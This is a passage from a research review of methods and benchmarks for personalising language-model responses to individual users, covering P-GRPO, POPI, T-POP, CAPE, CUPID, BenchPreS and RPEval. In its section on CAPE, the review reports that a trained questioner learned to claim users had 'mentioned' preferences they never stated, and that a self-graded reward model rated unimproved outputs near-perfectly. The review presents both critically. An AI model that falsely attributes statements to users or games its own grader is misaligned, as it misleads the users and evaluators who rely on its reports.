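*FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) applies meta-learning to the language model itself. It puts a few of the user's labelled comparisons in the prompt and trains the model, across many simulated users, to respond as that user would like. In one version, the model first writes a description of the user and then uses it to answer. Singh and colleagues point out that $N$ two-way choices can distinguish at most $2^N$ kinds of user, so four choices can separate up to 16 kinds and eight can separate up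 to 256. The model has to learn which kinds are worth separating. It was trained on more than a million synthetic preferences, and its answers beat unpersonalised ones 87% of the time with simulated users and 70% of the time with real people.

### Pooling within clusters of users

A system can also pool each person's data with that of similar people. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) does this during reinforcement learning. It builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method in which the model writes a batch of responses to one prompt and a reward function scores them. GRPO subtracts the batch's mean score from each response's score and divides the result by the batch's standard deviation. Training then makes responses that scored above the mean more likely and those that scored below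 it less likely.

The personalised version, P-GRPO, first sorts users into clusters. It then compares each score $R$ with the past scores for that user's cluster $p$, which have mean $\mu_p$ and standard deviation $\sigma_p$:

$$A = \frac{R - \mu_p}{\sigma_p}$$

Suppose a cluster of users tends to give low scores, averaging 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The model writes two responses that score 0.3 and two that score 0.4. GRPO gives the first pair −1 and the second +1, so it discourages two responses that match the cluster's average. P-GRPO gives the pairs 0 and +1. GRPO's normalised scores always average zero within a batch, so they don't reflect whether the whole batch was better or worse than usual for those users.

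Wang and colleagues tested this on film choices by having the model pick the film a person watched next. P-GRPO was right 75.7% of the time and GRPO 71.9%. VPL reached 75.3%, but its accuracy differed by 23 percentage points between the best- and worst-served clusters, compared with 11 for P-GRPO. The gain over GRPO depends on the setup. In another of their tests, with four films to choose from, it was only 2 points.

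Assigning users to clusters at random removed the benefit. Adding clusters helped up to a point, but with very many, each had too little data and performance fell. This is the partial-pooling trade-off again: the number of clusters controls how much each person's estimate depends on other people's data. Wang and colleagues also assume that people stay in the same cluster, so someone whose tastes change would still be compared with the wrong history.

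### A short written profile

A learned vector works only with the model that learned to read it. A written profile can go into any model's prompt, and the user can read it too. The difficulty is deciding what to write. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *POPI*, train one language model to write the profile and use a second to answer with it:

1. The writer reads what the system has about a user, such as four labelled comparisons, and produces eight candidate summaries.
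2. The answering model, which stays fixed, reads each summary along with a prompt and two possible responses.
3. A summary earns a higher reward the more it shifts the answering model towards the response that the user preferred.
4. GRPO makes the writer more likely to produce summaries like the successful ones.

The writer trains on thousands of users, so it learns which differences between people tend to matter. Four comparisons from a new user then only have to show where that person falls on those differences.

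One test used ELIX, a dataset from Singh and colleagues in which each simulated user wants scientific explanations at one of five educational levels. GPT-4o saw a description of each user and judged whether a personalised answer suited that user better than the base model's.

| What the answering model received | Extra length in tokens | Win rate over base model |
|---|---|---|
| The user's labelled comparisons | 3,175 | 49.3% |
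| Summary from an untrained writer | 536 | 47.4% |
| Short summary from an untrained writer | 79 | 47.5% |
| POPI summary | 53 | 63.8% |

Each win rate has a margin of error of about 5 points. The small answering model gained nothing from the raw comparisons, even though they contained everything the summary could contain. Shortening the untrained writer's summaries didn't help, so POPI's advantage came from what its summaries included. One of them, for a user with the persona of a child, included a request for "child-centric language and simple definitions". Other models could also use the summaries, with an average win rate of 70.8% across eight that took no part in the training.

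ELIX is an easy case because the writer only has to work out which of five levels a user wants. In Roleplay, another dataset from Singh and colleagues, the simulated users have complex personas, and a summary can capture only the preferences they reveal in eight comparisons on varied topics. The win rate there was 55.4% with the original answering model and averaged 52.6% with the other eight models.

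### Learning while the person uses it

For a new user, a system can collect the missing data as it goes. T-POP, which Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *T-POP*, propose for the cold start, leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small reward network for each user. The language model writes one token at a time, and T-POP scores each candidate token $v$ as

$$\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid y) + \omega\, r(y,v)$$

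Here $\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid y)$ is the probability the language model gives that token after the text $y$ so far, $r$ is the reward network's score, and $\omega$ sets how strongly the user's preferences count.

For each request, T-POP writes two responses. One follows the network's best current guess about the user. The other gets a bonus for going where the network is uncertain, so that the user's choice between them is informative. The network retrains after every choice. (Asking the user a direct question is another way of getting this information.)

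Qu and colleagues tested T-POP by having GPT-4o play users who wanted creative, verbose, concise or uplifting answers. Most of the improvement came within the first 20 choices, and performance peaked after 40 to 60. GPT-4o also acted as the judge, and preferred T-POP's answers to the base model's 94.2% of the time on average. But naming the wanted quality in the prompt won about 89% of the time, so when one word can describe a user's taste, 20 rounds of comparison are little better than typing that word.

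It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the user's choices. Qu and colleagues reversed some of the choices at random. With about half of them reversed, the choices carried almost no information about what the user wanted, yet the answers still scored 0.610 for fitting the wanted quality, compared with 0.656 with clean choices and 0.451 with an untrained reward network. More than three quarters of the gain remained with nearly random feedback, so something other than learning about the user probably produced much of it. Qu and colleagues instead treat the slow decline at lower noise levels as robustness.

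### When other users make the shared part learnable

Most of these methods rely on shared features that they have to learn from the users themselves. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, asks when that is possible, for a model in which user $i$ values response $y$ at

$$R_i(x,y) = \lambda_i \cdot \phi(x,y)$$

The features $\phi$ are the same for everyone and the weights $\lambda_i$ are personal. Both are unknown at the start.

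Suppose there are two features, detail and warmth, and every user cares twice as much about detail as about warmth. Their choices then depend only on the combination "twice detail plus warmth", so a model could get both features wrong in ways that cancel out and still predict every choice. Adding users who weigh detail and warmth differently would expose the mistake. Kang's *user-diversity condition* requires the users' weights to together cover every direction in which an error in the features could change some user's best response. The condition holds if the weights cover as many independent directions as there are features, which requires at least as many users as features.

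Kang measures performance by *regret*, the value a user loses when the model's top-ranked response isn't the user's true favourite. If the condition holds, the total regret of a simple greedy learner, which always acts on its current best estimate, stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. With a fixed dataset, the number of comparisons needed to bring expected regret below $\varepsilon$ grows only like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so each halving of expected regret takes about the same number of extra comparisons. If the condition fails, every learner in a broad class accumulates regret that grows at least like $\log T$ over $T$ interactions. Such a learner never entirely stops making mistakes, but they become rare, since $\log T$ only doubles between a thousand interactions and a million.

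The theorem assumes that the true rewards fit the model and that each user's best response beats the runner-up by some minimum margin. Given that margin, it is hard to see how the diversity condition could fail. An error in the features that no current user's choices can reveal doesn't change any current user's best response. An error that is almost impossible to detect could change a user's best response only if that user's top two responses were nearly tied, which the margin rules out. Kang's result for fixed datasets doesn't use the diversity condition.

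Diversity matters more clearly for new users, whom the theorem doesn't cover because it assumes a fixed set. Someone who cares only about warmth would get poor responses from a model that hadn't learned to separate warmth from detail, and there might be no choice of personal weights that fixes this. Kang compares the diversity condition to results on transfer learning, where earlier tasks must be varied enough to reveal the features a later task needs.

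The guarantees also give little information about learning from small amounts of data. Kang ran the greedy learner in a simulation with ten users and ten features. Total regret levelled off within the first 200,000 rounds, or about 20,000 comparisons per user, while the median PRISM participant supplied 19 comparisons.

### A better reward model may not write better answers

Nearly all the accuracy figures for reward models measure whether a model can pick out the response a user preferred, but an assistant has to write the response. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested whether reward models that are better at picking also lead to better written responses. Because retraining a language model for every user would be too expensive, they used personal reward models to steer a fixed language model token by token, much as T-POP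 does.

They first checked whether the combined score from the language model and the reward model still ranked the user's preferred response higher. On Reddit summaries, Kendall's rank correlation between the reward model's own accuracy and this combined accuracy ranged from 0.08 to 0.31, depending on the size of the language model. Without ties, a correlation of 0.31 means that the more accurate of two reward models also gives the more accurate combined ranking about 65% of the time. At 0.08, it does so 54% of the time, little better than chance. LoRe did well on both measures, with 83% and 81%. On PRISM, a pooled reward model was more accurate than every personal one.

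Ranking still isn't writing, so Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP, a test with real text by known authors. The model reads the abstract of a research paper and writes a title, and the researchers measure how many words it shares with the title the author chose. For the ranking test, the model has to prefer the author's title to that of a similar paper. These are the results with a language model of 7 billion parameters:

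| Method | Accuracy of reward model | Word overlap with author's title |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 45.5 |
| Pooled reward model | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| LoRe, trained in alternating steps | 85.0% | 41.1 |
| Eight relevant examples from the same author in the prompt | – | 48.9 |

A 19-point gap in reward model accuracy made no difference to the titles, and one of the most accurate reward models made them worse. P-RLHF, which doesn't use a separate reward model, ranked the author's title higher 77.6% of the time, but its own titles scored only 40.7, compared with 40.3 for an unpersonalised model of the same small size.

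One reason may be that these reward models learn to score complete responses, while steering requires a score for every unfinished one. Rezk and colleagues also tried a reward model that scores one token at a time, and it had the same problem. When they used it to grade its own results, it scored the steered titles higher than the unsteered ones 99.8% of the time, although the steered titles overlapped slightly less with the authors' titles. A developer who uses the same reward model to produce and grade answers can therefore see a near-perfect win rate even when the answers haven't improved.

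Putting a user's past examples in the prompt worked best with the two larger language models, though not with the smallest. It isn't clear that the examples worked by conveying personal style. Titles by other researchers might also have helped, by showing what a paper's title usually looks like, but no baseline included them. The pooled model's 85% accuracy also suggests that picking the right title depends more on the paper's subject than on its author's taste.

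POPI's results seem to suggest the opposite. Across 27 combinations of method and dataset, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.80 between accuracy and the judged quality of the answers. But they measured accuracy on the same language model that wrote the answers, so no information could be lost between a separate reward model and the model it steers. Pooling the datasets also raises the correlation, because methods tend to score well on both measures when the dataset is easy. For Roleplay alone, the published results give a correlation of only about 0.34. LoRe and one version of PAL had almost the same accuracy on that dataset, 66.8% and 66.6%, but LoRe's answers beat the base model's 65% of the time, while PAL's did so only 28% of the time.

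## Does the same person want different responses in different tasks?

Most methods in the last section learn one set of preferences for each user and apply it to every request. That is enough if Alice differs from other people in the same way whatever she asks about. PrefDisco assumes that these differences change with the task, so its model gives each user a new set of preferences for every problem.

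Li and colleagues imagine a very large set of attributes that a response could adapt to, only a few of which are relevant to any given problem. Someone who wants a physics explanation may care about analogies and visual aids but is unlikely to care about ethical context. As before, a response's score is the weighted average of its grades on the relevant attributes.

Suppose that jargon and warmth are the relevant attributes for Alice's medical question. When she is studying for an exam, she wants technical terms and moderate warmth, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. In a medical emergency of her own, she wants plain words and a lot of warmth, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6. Three possible responses might then score as follows, out of 5:

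| Response | Exam | Emergency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical and brisk | 0.8×5 + 0.2×3 = 4.6 | 0.4×1 + 0.6×1 = 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Plain and reassuring | 0.8×1 + 0.2×3 = 1.4 | 0.4×5 + 0.6×5 = 5.0 | 3.2 |
| In between | 0.8×3 + 0.2×5 = 3.4 | 0.4×3 + 0.6×3 = 3.0 | 3.2 |

None of the three responses averages more than 3.2, but an assistant that gave the technical response for the exam and the reassuring one for the emergency would average 4.8.

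The benchmark's own profiles are much longer. One of its invented users is a 70-year-old flower arranger from Hanoi who needs help with a competition maths problem on the percentage of girls at a school party. Her profile for this problem lists 23 attributes. Claude 3.5 Haiku's generic answer was correct but had a weighted average score of 2.82. It scored 5 on attributes with 29% of the weight, such as step-by-step structure; 3 on those with 33%; and 1 on the other 38%, which included pictures and gardening analogies. The score fell when the model asked her questions before answering.

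### When asking questions makes the answer worse

Li and colleagues built their test from ten existing benchmarks, which cover mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and social reasoning. Language models invented 100 users with different personalities and backgrounds. Each benchmark supplied 100 problems, and ten of the users asked about each problem, which makes 10,000 scenarios in total. The researchers then tested 21 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all from 2025 or earlier, under three conditions:

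- **Generic:** the model received only the problem.
- **Questioning:** the model had instructions to find out the user's preferences before answering, in a conversation of up to five turns.
- **Full information:** the model received the user's complete profile.

A language model played the user, giving short answers and volunteering nothing, and GPT-4.1 graded the responses. If $S_g$, $S_q$ and $S_f$ are a model's average scores under the three conditions, the benefit of questioning is

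$$100 \times \frac{S_q - S_g}{S_f - S_g}$$

A result of 100 means that asking questions worked as well as having the full profile, and a negative result means that the model would have done better by asking none.

The result was negative in 61 of the 210 combinations of model and benchmark. Li and colleagues describe this as 29% of personalisation attempts, but each combination averages many conversations, so the figure doesn't measure how often a single conversation went wrong. The harm varied a lot. OpenAI's o3 scored −50 on a logic benchmark, while six of the negative results were within one point of zero. Gains were modest. The best combination closed 40% of the gap between the generic response and the full-information one, and the average over all 210 was about 7%.

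One possible reason is that the models asked very few questions. The paper gives the average as 1.42 in one place and 1.48 in another, and models that asked more tended to produce better-aligned answers (correlation 0.445). But when Li and colleagues fixed the number of questions at two, four or eight, extra questions helped on social reasoning and hurt on some of the mathematics and science benchmarks.

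Subject alone doesn't explain the results, though. Questioning closed almost none of the gap on the logic benchmark and about 2% on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, but 12% on AIME, a harder mathematics competition. That was the highest average of any benchmark, slightly more than the 10% for social reasoning.

Adapting to the user also made the models less accurate. They answered 65.2% of problems correctly in the generic condition, 61.8% with the full profile and 60.1% after questioning. The contrast between subjects was clearer for accuracy. Li and colleagues report that it fell by 3.5% for mathematical reasoning and rose by 3.1% for social reasoning. The largest loss was 12.1%, on AIME, and the largest gain was 5.4%, on a test of common sense.

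Accuracy fell even when the model received the profile and asked no questions, so conversation can't be the only cause. Li and colleagues suspect that training on problems with checkable answers teaches models a narrow range of solution methods, which fail when a user needs a different one, such as an explanation without calculus. They didn't test this. A simpler explanation is that adding 20 or more instructions may reduce accuracy whatever they contain. The experiment didn't include an equally long list of instructions unrelated to the user, so it can't rule this out. Newer models are much better at mathematics and may lose less accuracy.

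### Choosing better questions

If each task raises different attributes, cold start isn't limited to new users. An assistant that has helped someone with code for a year may still know nothing about how that person wants to hear about a diagnosis. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, follow up PrefDisco with a method for this situation called CAPE. It works as follows:

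1. Before meeting the user, CAPE learns from other people's complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. People who want detailed explanations, for example, often want worked examples too.
2. It asks the user about one attribute, usually one whose answer is hard to predict or would reveal a lot about the others.
3. It uses the answer to update its estimates for all the attributes, including those it never asks about, and then picks the next question.
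4. After five questions, it passes the predicted profile to a language model, which writes the response.

In one example, CAPE asks two users the same first question, about conversational tone. It next asks the user who likes that tone about humour, and the user who dislikes it about formal definitions. The predictions need only a linear regression with about 12,000 parameters, far fewer than a language model has.

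Bose and colleagues tested CAPE on four of PrefDisco's benchmarks. Each problem had 15 possible attributes, and a typical user cared about two to four of them. The figures below show what percentage of the gap between the generic and full-information responses each method closed.

| Method | Medicine | Competition maths | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model told to ask questions | 22 | 29 | 31 | 18 |
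| Language model trained to ask, using GRPO | 71 | 76 | 71 | 55 |
| Population average, no questions | 73 | 74 | 82 | 72 |
| CAPE | 77 | 80 | 87 | 78 |

In the third row, a response written for the simulated population's average preferences, with no information about the person asking, closed about three-quarters of the gap. CAPE's five questions added only four to six percentage points. The generic response was therefore far from the population mean, and most of its shortfall came from that distance, the $(y-m)^2$ term in the squared-loss calculation, rather than from differences between users.

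Some of that advantage may be an artefact of the test. A model given the population average had a list of preferences for the attributes that the judge might grade, while a model writing a generic response had no such list. The simulated users may also have been more alike than real people are. However, Bose and colleagues had removed the most common attributes to make the users harder to predict, which should have made the population average less effective.

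The choice of questions made little difference. With five questions picked at random, responses scored at most a few hundredths of a point lower on the five-point scale than with five chosen by CAPE. Nearly all the benefit came from using each answer to predict preferences the questions hadn't covered. When Bose and colleagues removed that step, performance stayed close to the population average regardless of the number of questions.

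CAPE's users were also simulated. In one variant, Bose and colleagues trained a questioner on simulated users who added a sentence or two to each answer. The questioner learned to begin its questions with "You mentioned" and then refer to preferences that the user had never mentioned. The simulated users did not object to this obvious fault, but a real person probably would have.

### Finding the right preference in past conversations

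An assistant can ask the user fewer questions by consulting earlier conversations, but if preferences depend on the situation, it has to work out which conversations apply. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for this. In its main example, a researcher wants help revising papers. For papers with Dr Chen, the researcher wants to emphasise classical methods, because the two have disagreed about this before. For papers with Dr Park, who favours computational methods, the researcher wants the opposite.

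Each preference in CUPID belongs to one *context factor*, such as a person, place, tool or activity. Kim and colleagues constructed the data with language models, mainly Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

1. The model wrote 252 detailed personas. For each one it invented eight context factors, each with a backstory and a preference, and made two of the preferences conflict.
2. It planned a series of sessions in which the persona asks for help with a task and mentions one of the factors.
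3. One model then played the user and another the assistant. The user model graded each reply from 1 to 10 and hinted at what was wrong without stating the preference. The conversation continued until a reply earned a 10.

The model under test reads eight of these sessions and a new request. The request mentions a familiar factor but not the preference that goes with it, and the model must either state that preference or write a response that satisfies it.

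The 756 test cases fall into three equal groups. In the *consistent* cases, at least one earlier session involves the same factor and the same preference. The *contrastive* cases add a session in which a different factor goes with the opposite preference, as with Dr Chen and Dr Park. In the *changing* cases, the user used to hold the opposite preference about the same factor but changed their mind.

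To grade a stated preference, GPT-4o breaks it and the true preference into short checklists and compares them. Precision is the share of the model's items that match the true preference, recall is the share of the true items that the model found, and F1 combines the two. GPT-4o also grades written responses from 1 to 10. These are the results for five of the ten models:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 with only the relevant sessions | Response score | Response score when told the preference |
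|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49.1 | 64.6 | 55.8 | 76.3 | 7.16 | 9.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.0 | 59.5 | 49.3 | 70.8 | 7.68 | 9.66 |
| GPT-4o | 36.6 | 52.1 | 43.0 | 65.8 | 6.46 | 9.20 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.2 | 45.1 | 36.2 | 66.5 | 4.93 | 8.84 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 | 30.7 | 28.6 | 52.5 | 4.76 | 7.36 |

Most of the models could write a suitable response once they had the preference, but they had difficulty identifying it. Removing the irrelevant sessions raised F1 by roughly 20 to 30 points. Kim and colleagues read 50 of DeepSeek-R1's worst inferences and found that 86% had taken a preference from the wrong context. Half of Llama's mistakes, by contrast, came from guessing something obvious from the new request alone.

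Most models did best on the changing cases, which Kim and colleagues had expected to be hard. This is probably because models rely most on the latest sessions, which are the ones that apply after a change of mind. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, the two most accurate models overall, did better on the consistent cases. A good score on changing cases may therefore show only that a model relies on recent conversations, and such a model would give the wrong response if Dr Park came up last but the new paper was with Dr Chen.

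Having models summarise each session first, as an assistant with a memory feature might, raised Mistral 7B's F1 by about 13 points but didn't help the strongest models. Precision stayed low even with summaries, so the models were still including preferences from other contexts.

### Preferences that the designers put there

PrefDisco and CUPID both build in preferences that depend on the task, so neither can show that real people's preferences do. Kim and colleagues chose preferences for CUPID that nobody could predict from common sense, so almost everything a model has to learn in it is user-task interaction. Human annotators confirmed that the conversations expressed the preferences and rated the requests as realistic (4.08 out of 5 on average), but they didn't judge how often real people would want opposite things from one week to the next.

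In PrefDisco, a language model chose the relevant attributes for each problem and wrote each user's preferences. Three graduate students checked the relevance labels for 20 scenarios, and their agreement was moderate (Fleiss' kappa of 0.463, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The paper also reports that the students matched their own majority verdict 61.5% of the time, which must be a mistake. When three people answer a yes-or-no question, at least two are always in the majority, so the average can't fall below 67%. The students judged only which attributes were relevant to a task, not whether one person's preferences would change between tasks.

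Li and colleagues cite a psychology study, *Whence differences in value priorities?* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011), to justify preferences that depend on context. But that study compares people and countries with each other, using surveys of up to 84,887 people in 62 countries, and doesn't follow the same person from one context to another. Its main finding is that people in different countries agree about the importance of values more than they disagree.

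*Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a later benchmark whose users are four characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and the American version of *The Office*. The researchers used the scripts to work out how each character would want an assistant to behave on 14 attributes, such as tone and how much it should do without asking. Of the 56 combinations of character and attribute, 18 had different settings for work and personal life. So about two-thirds of the preferences stayed the same, even though the benchmark was designed to test assistants on preferences that vary. However, these are sitcom characters, and the researchers chose the settings themselves where the scripts offered no evidence.

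### What people choose for different tasks

Claims that real people's preferences vary between tasks are more common than measurements of that variation. The position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, for instance, contrasts someone casually exploring a topic with the same person making a critical decision, but reports no data on how their preferences differ.

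The most direct measurements come from Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Communication Preferences of Information Workers in Engagement with Text-Based Conversational Agents*. They asked 327 employees of a large American technology company to set up a chatbot for seven applications. Participants talked to each chatbot while moving sliders for five traits, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), and saw its replies change. Average settings differed between applications for every trait. The widest differences for four of them were:

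| Trait | Highest average | Lowest average |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 3.41 (wellbeing) | 2.14 (coding) |
| Human-like manner | 3.08 (story writing) | 2.14 (coding) |
| Humour | 2.67 (story writing) | 1.77 (customer service) |
| Formality | 2.89 (customer service) | 2.10 (computer games) |

The same people set up every chatbot, so these differences can't come from different kinds of people using different applications. This is good evidence that the task changes what people want, but weaker evidence about what they want from finished answers, because the chatbots couldn't solve real problems. Seeing seven labelled applications in turn may also have encouraged people to choose different settings.

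However, the averages measure only $b_t$, the task's effect on everyone, and an assistant could adapt to that without a user profile. Judging from the published standard errors, people's empathy settings for a single application had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, as large as the gap between the averages for wellbeing and coding. Some of that spread reflects preferences that people hold across applications. Twelve participants objected to empathy from a chatbot in any application, and people in technical jobs wanted a less human-like manner than people in business roles did. The rest could be noise or an interaction between person and task, which are hard to separate because no participant set up the same chatbot twice. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have seven settings of each trait from each person, so they could measure how consistently people keep their position relative to others,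 but they report only averages.

PrefDisco's other assumption, that only a few attributes matter in any one task, has some support. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) sorts the reasons people might prefer one chatbot answer to another into 21 categories. In a check with 50 people, raters chose "other reasons" only 8.35% of the time, so the categories cover most of what people said mattered. Within any one topic, a handful of categories often accounted for most preferences. This finding also describes people in general.

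*Personality Matters* (Yunusov, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing whether a change of task affects different people differently. The researchers sorted 32 students into four personality types and had each student complete four tasks with only one model, either GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Students of one type, described as responsible and detail-oriented, rated GPT-4 higher for analysing data (3.5 out of 5, against 1.75 for Claude) but Claude higher for finding information (4.25, against 3.25 for GPT-4). Only this type showed that reversal, as we might expect if personality and task interacted. But only four students of each type used each model, so two or three unusual students could have produced the whole pattern.

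### How consistent people are across roles

Psychologists have better data on the related question of whether people hold the same values in different parts of their lives. Daniel, Schiefer and Knafo (2012), in *One and Not the Same*, asked adolescents in Israel and Germany to rate the importance of four values: achievement, kindness towards others, conformity and independence. Each person rated the same items three times, once as a family member, once as a student and once as an Israeli or German. The main analysis covers 2,008 adolescents from the majority population of each country.

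The researchers measured whether people who rated a value higher than their peers did in one role also did so in another. The correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.60, averaging 0.42 in Israel and 0.52 in Germany. People who cared about politeness at home therefore tended to care about it at school too, but there were many exceptions.

These correlations allow a rough estimate of the interaction if we assume that the ratings split up in the same way as preferences about responses, with roles in place of tasks and some random error added. The correlation between two roles is then the general tendency's share of the variance between people, which is 42% in Israel and 52% in Germany. The rest is interaction and error combined. The error was large because the questionnaire measured each value with only three items, with an average reliability of 0.65. Dividing the correlations by 0.65 roughly corrects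 for this and raises the general tendency's share of the stable differences to about 65% in Israel and 80% in Germany. The interaction would make up the other 20 to 35%.

If preferences about responses behaved like these values, an assistant would mostly need to learn a person's general tendency, but the interaction would still be too large to ignore. Those preferences may well behave differently, because values such as kindness are part of how people see themselves, which may make them steadier than a taste for short answers. The reliability figure also measures only how well the three items agree with one another, so it misses any error from day-to-day changes in mood.

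The averages can conceal people whose preferences reverse between roles. Daniel and colleagues also asked adolescents from minority groups to rate their values as members of their ethnic group. In Israel, these ratings correlated positively with the ratings for other roles, but among immigrants in Germany, the correlations were negative for independence and conformity. Immigrants who valued independence more than average as students tended to value it less than average as members of their ethnic group. An assistant that knew how much they valued independence in one of these roles would have made a better guess about the other by assuming they were average than by assuming their preference stayed the same.

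## Can one profile serve every task?

A stored profile can make an assistant's answer worse even when everything in it is true. Assistants with a memory feature often put the whole profile at the start of each conversation, so a request for help with a tax letter comes with the user's nickname, diet and fondness for emojis. The model then has to pick out the relevant facts, and it may apply a preference where the user wouldn't want it or miss the few useful facts among many irrelevant ones.

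### Preferences applied in the wrong setting

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *BenchPreS*, measured how often models apply a user's preferences when they should leave them out. They invented 10 users, each with a memory of about 152 entries. Most entries were facts, such as the person's finances, but five were preferences about writing: a role to adopt, a format, a tone, markers such as emojis or bold type, and a nickname. Ten models then wrote messages on behalf of every user for 39 pairs of a recipient and a task, such as applying to a bank's loan officer for a personal loan.

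Three of the researchers independently labelled whether each preference belonged in each message, and the benchmark kept only the cases on which all three agreed. About a third of the preferences belonged. In a message to a tax agent, for example, bold type was acceptable but humour wasn't. A language model then checked which preferences the messages reflected, and it agreed with human checkers 89% of the time. The last column below shows the results when the prompt also told the model writing the messages to include only the preferences that suited the task.

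| Model | Appropriate preferences applied | Inappropriate preferences applied | Inappropriate preferences applied, with the extra instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.7% | 86.5% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 61.2% | 40.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.9% | 53.0% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.3% | 41.0% | 21.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 38.5% | – |

One message explained a tenant's rental history in the voice of a comedian, and another introduced the user as "Rambo" to an insurance agent. All ten models could list every preference when asked, so forgetting didn't cause these errors. Having the preferences in memory sometimes made the whole message worse. Gemini's scores for completing the task fell from 4.9 to 3.7 out of 5 when they were included, although GPT-5.2's didn't fall.

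Yoon and colleagues conclude that models adjust how much they follow preferences overall, rather than choosing which ones to follow. That describes Mistral, which applied few preferences, whether appropriate or not. It fits the other four models less well, because they applied almost the same share of appropriate preferences while their error rates ranged from 41% to 86%. A model can evidently become more selective without ignoring preferences it should follow.

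The extra instruction also reduced errors sharply in three of the four models, while their use of appropriate preferences fell by less than four percentage points. Gemini's memory was the same in both conditions, so most of its errors came from how it used the profile rather than what the profile contained. Step-by-step reasoning was no substitute for the instruction, because on its own it made models apply more preferences, both appropriate and inappropriate. With the instruction, the reasoning version of Qwen3 235B did better than the ordinary version on both measures.

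These error rates apply to formal messages in which the right choice is clear. The researchers left out situations such as negotiating with a former partner, where people might reasonably disagree about whether a joke would help.

### Preferences that don't matter to the request

For many everyday requests, no rule of etiquette determines how an assistant should use a stored preference. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) introduces RPEval, a test for these cases. Each item pairs a request with a stored preference and a label for how the assistant should use it. The label is *ignore* if the preference is irrelevant, *support* if the answer should combine it with general suggestions, and *dominate* if the whole answer should respect it. GPT-4.1 wrote the requests, then a preference to fit each label, and people checked the 953 items in the final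 test set.

The researchers also read 200 failed conversations, half of them from a commercial assistant, and sorted the failures into five types. These are their examples:

| Error | Stored preference | Request | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter bubble | High-protein food | Vegetable dishes for a child | Added a protein to every dish |
| Redundant information | Elegant tableware | Packing list for camping with a dog | Added matching bowls and a small vase |
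| Low feasibility | Challenging travel routes | A family drive with a child | Suggested a gravel road and a hike on the wild Great Wall |
| Verbose generation | Competitive video games | Calming crafts for a restless child | Gave good ideas but kept mentioning the games |
| Under-personalisation | No films over two hours | Highly rated recent films | Recommended only longer films |

Under-personalisation was rare, while filter bubbles and redundant information were common. The same bias appeared when models only had to choose the right label, even though the prompt told them to consider whether the preference applied:

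| | Ignore | Support | Dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 100% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% |

When three to eight preferences appeared together, people labelled the whole set correctly 73% of the time, but no model exceeded 6%. A real memory holds far more preferences, so an assistant that used all of them would probably make at least one mistake in most answers.

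Feng and colleagues say that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, but in the first column of the table the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, has the lowest score. The pattern does appear when the models write full answers with the same reminder in the prompt. Qwen correctly ignored the preference in 38% of cases, compared with 2% to 8% for the larger models. Four models from three companies are too few to establish a trend with size.

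Details from a profile may enter an answer even when they are irrelevant, because models tend to repeat words from the prompt. In one case, a user whose profile mentioned lively reunions at home asked for a Valentine's Day present for a moody cat. Words such as "reunion" and "lively" had almost no chance of appearing in the answer without the profile, but became much more likely once the profile was in the prompt.

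The reminder helped much less here than the similar instruction did in BenchPreS, perhaps because a joke to a court clerk breaks a familiar rule, while a stylish dog bowl is just unnecessary.

A method called RP-Reasoner worked better. It ranks the three possible uses of a preference by how plausible each is for this user and how naturally the request would express it. Someone who wanted high-protein dishes for a child would probably have mentioned protein, so a request that doesn't mention it makes that use less likely. The use with the best combined rank guides the answer. With this method, GPT-4.1's written answers correctly ignored an irrelevant preference 70% of the time, up from 6%. When there were several preferences, though, it still handled all of them correctly in only 26% of cases.

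The researchers also report that RP-Reasoner fixed about 80% of the failures they collected from the commercial assistant. Its improvement over an ordinary prompt was smaller, because that prompt already handled every preference correctly in 48% of those cases, and RP-Reasoner raised this to 73%.

### When the useful information looks unrelated

Retrieving only the entries that resemble the request does not reliably avoid the problem, because an entry can resemble a request and still make the response worse. The usual method converts each text into a vector and compares the vectors, so texts about similar things score as similar. A taste for strong rhythms resembles a request for audio to fall asleep to, since both are about sound, but applying it would keep the user awake. On RPEval, a classifier based on this kind of similarity chose the right label 36% of the time, compared with 33% for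 random guessing among three labels.

Retrieval can also leave out information that the assistant needs. *VIBE-Bench* (Jiang, Deng et al., 2026) contains conversations in which invented users talk about their jobs and hobbies and later describe something distressing. The assistant has to choose a suitable way to help the user cope, such as suggesting another way to see the event. The right choice depends on the user's personality, which shows only in the earlier conversations. A chat about sport might therefore be relevant to advice about a family argument, even though the two share few words.

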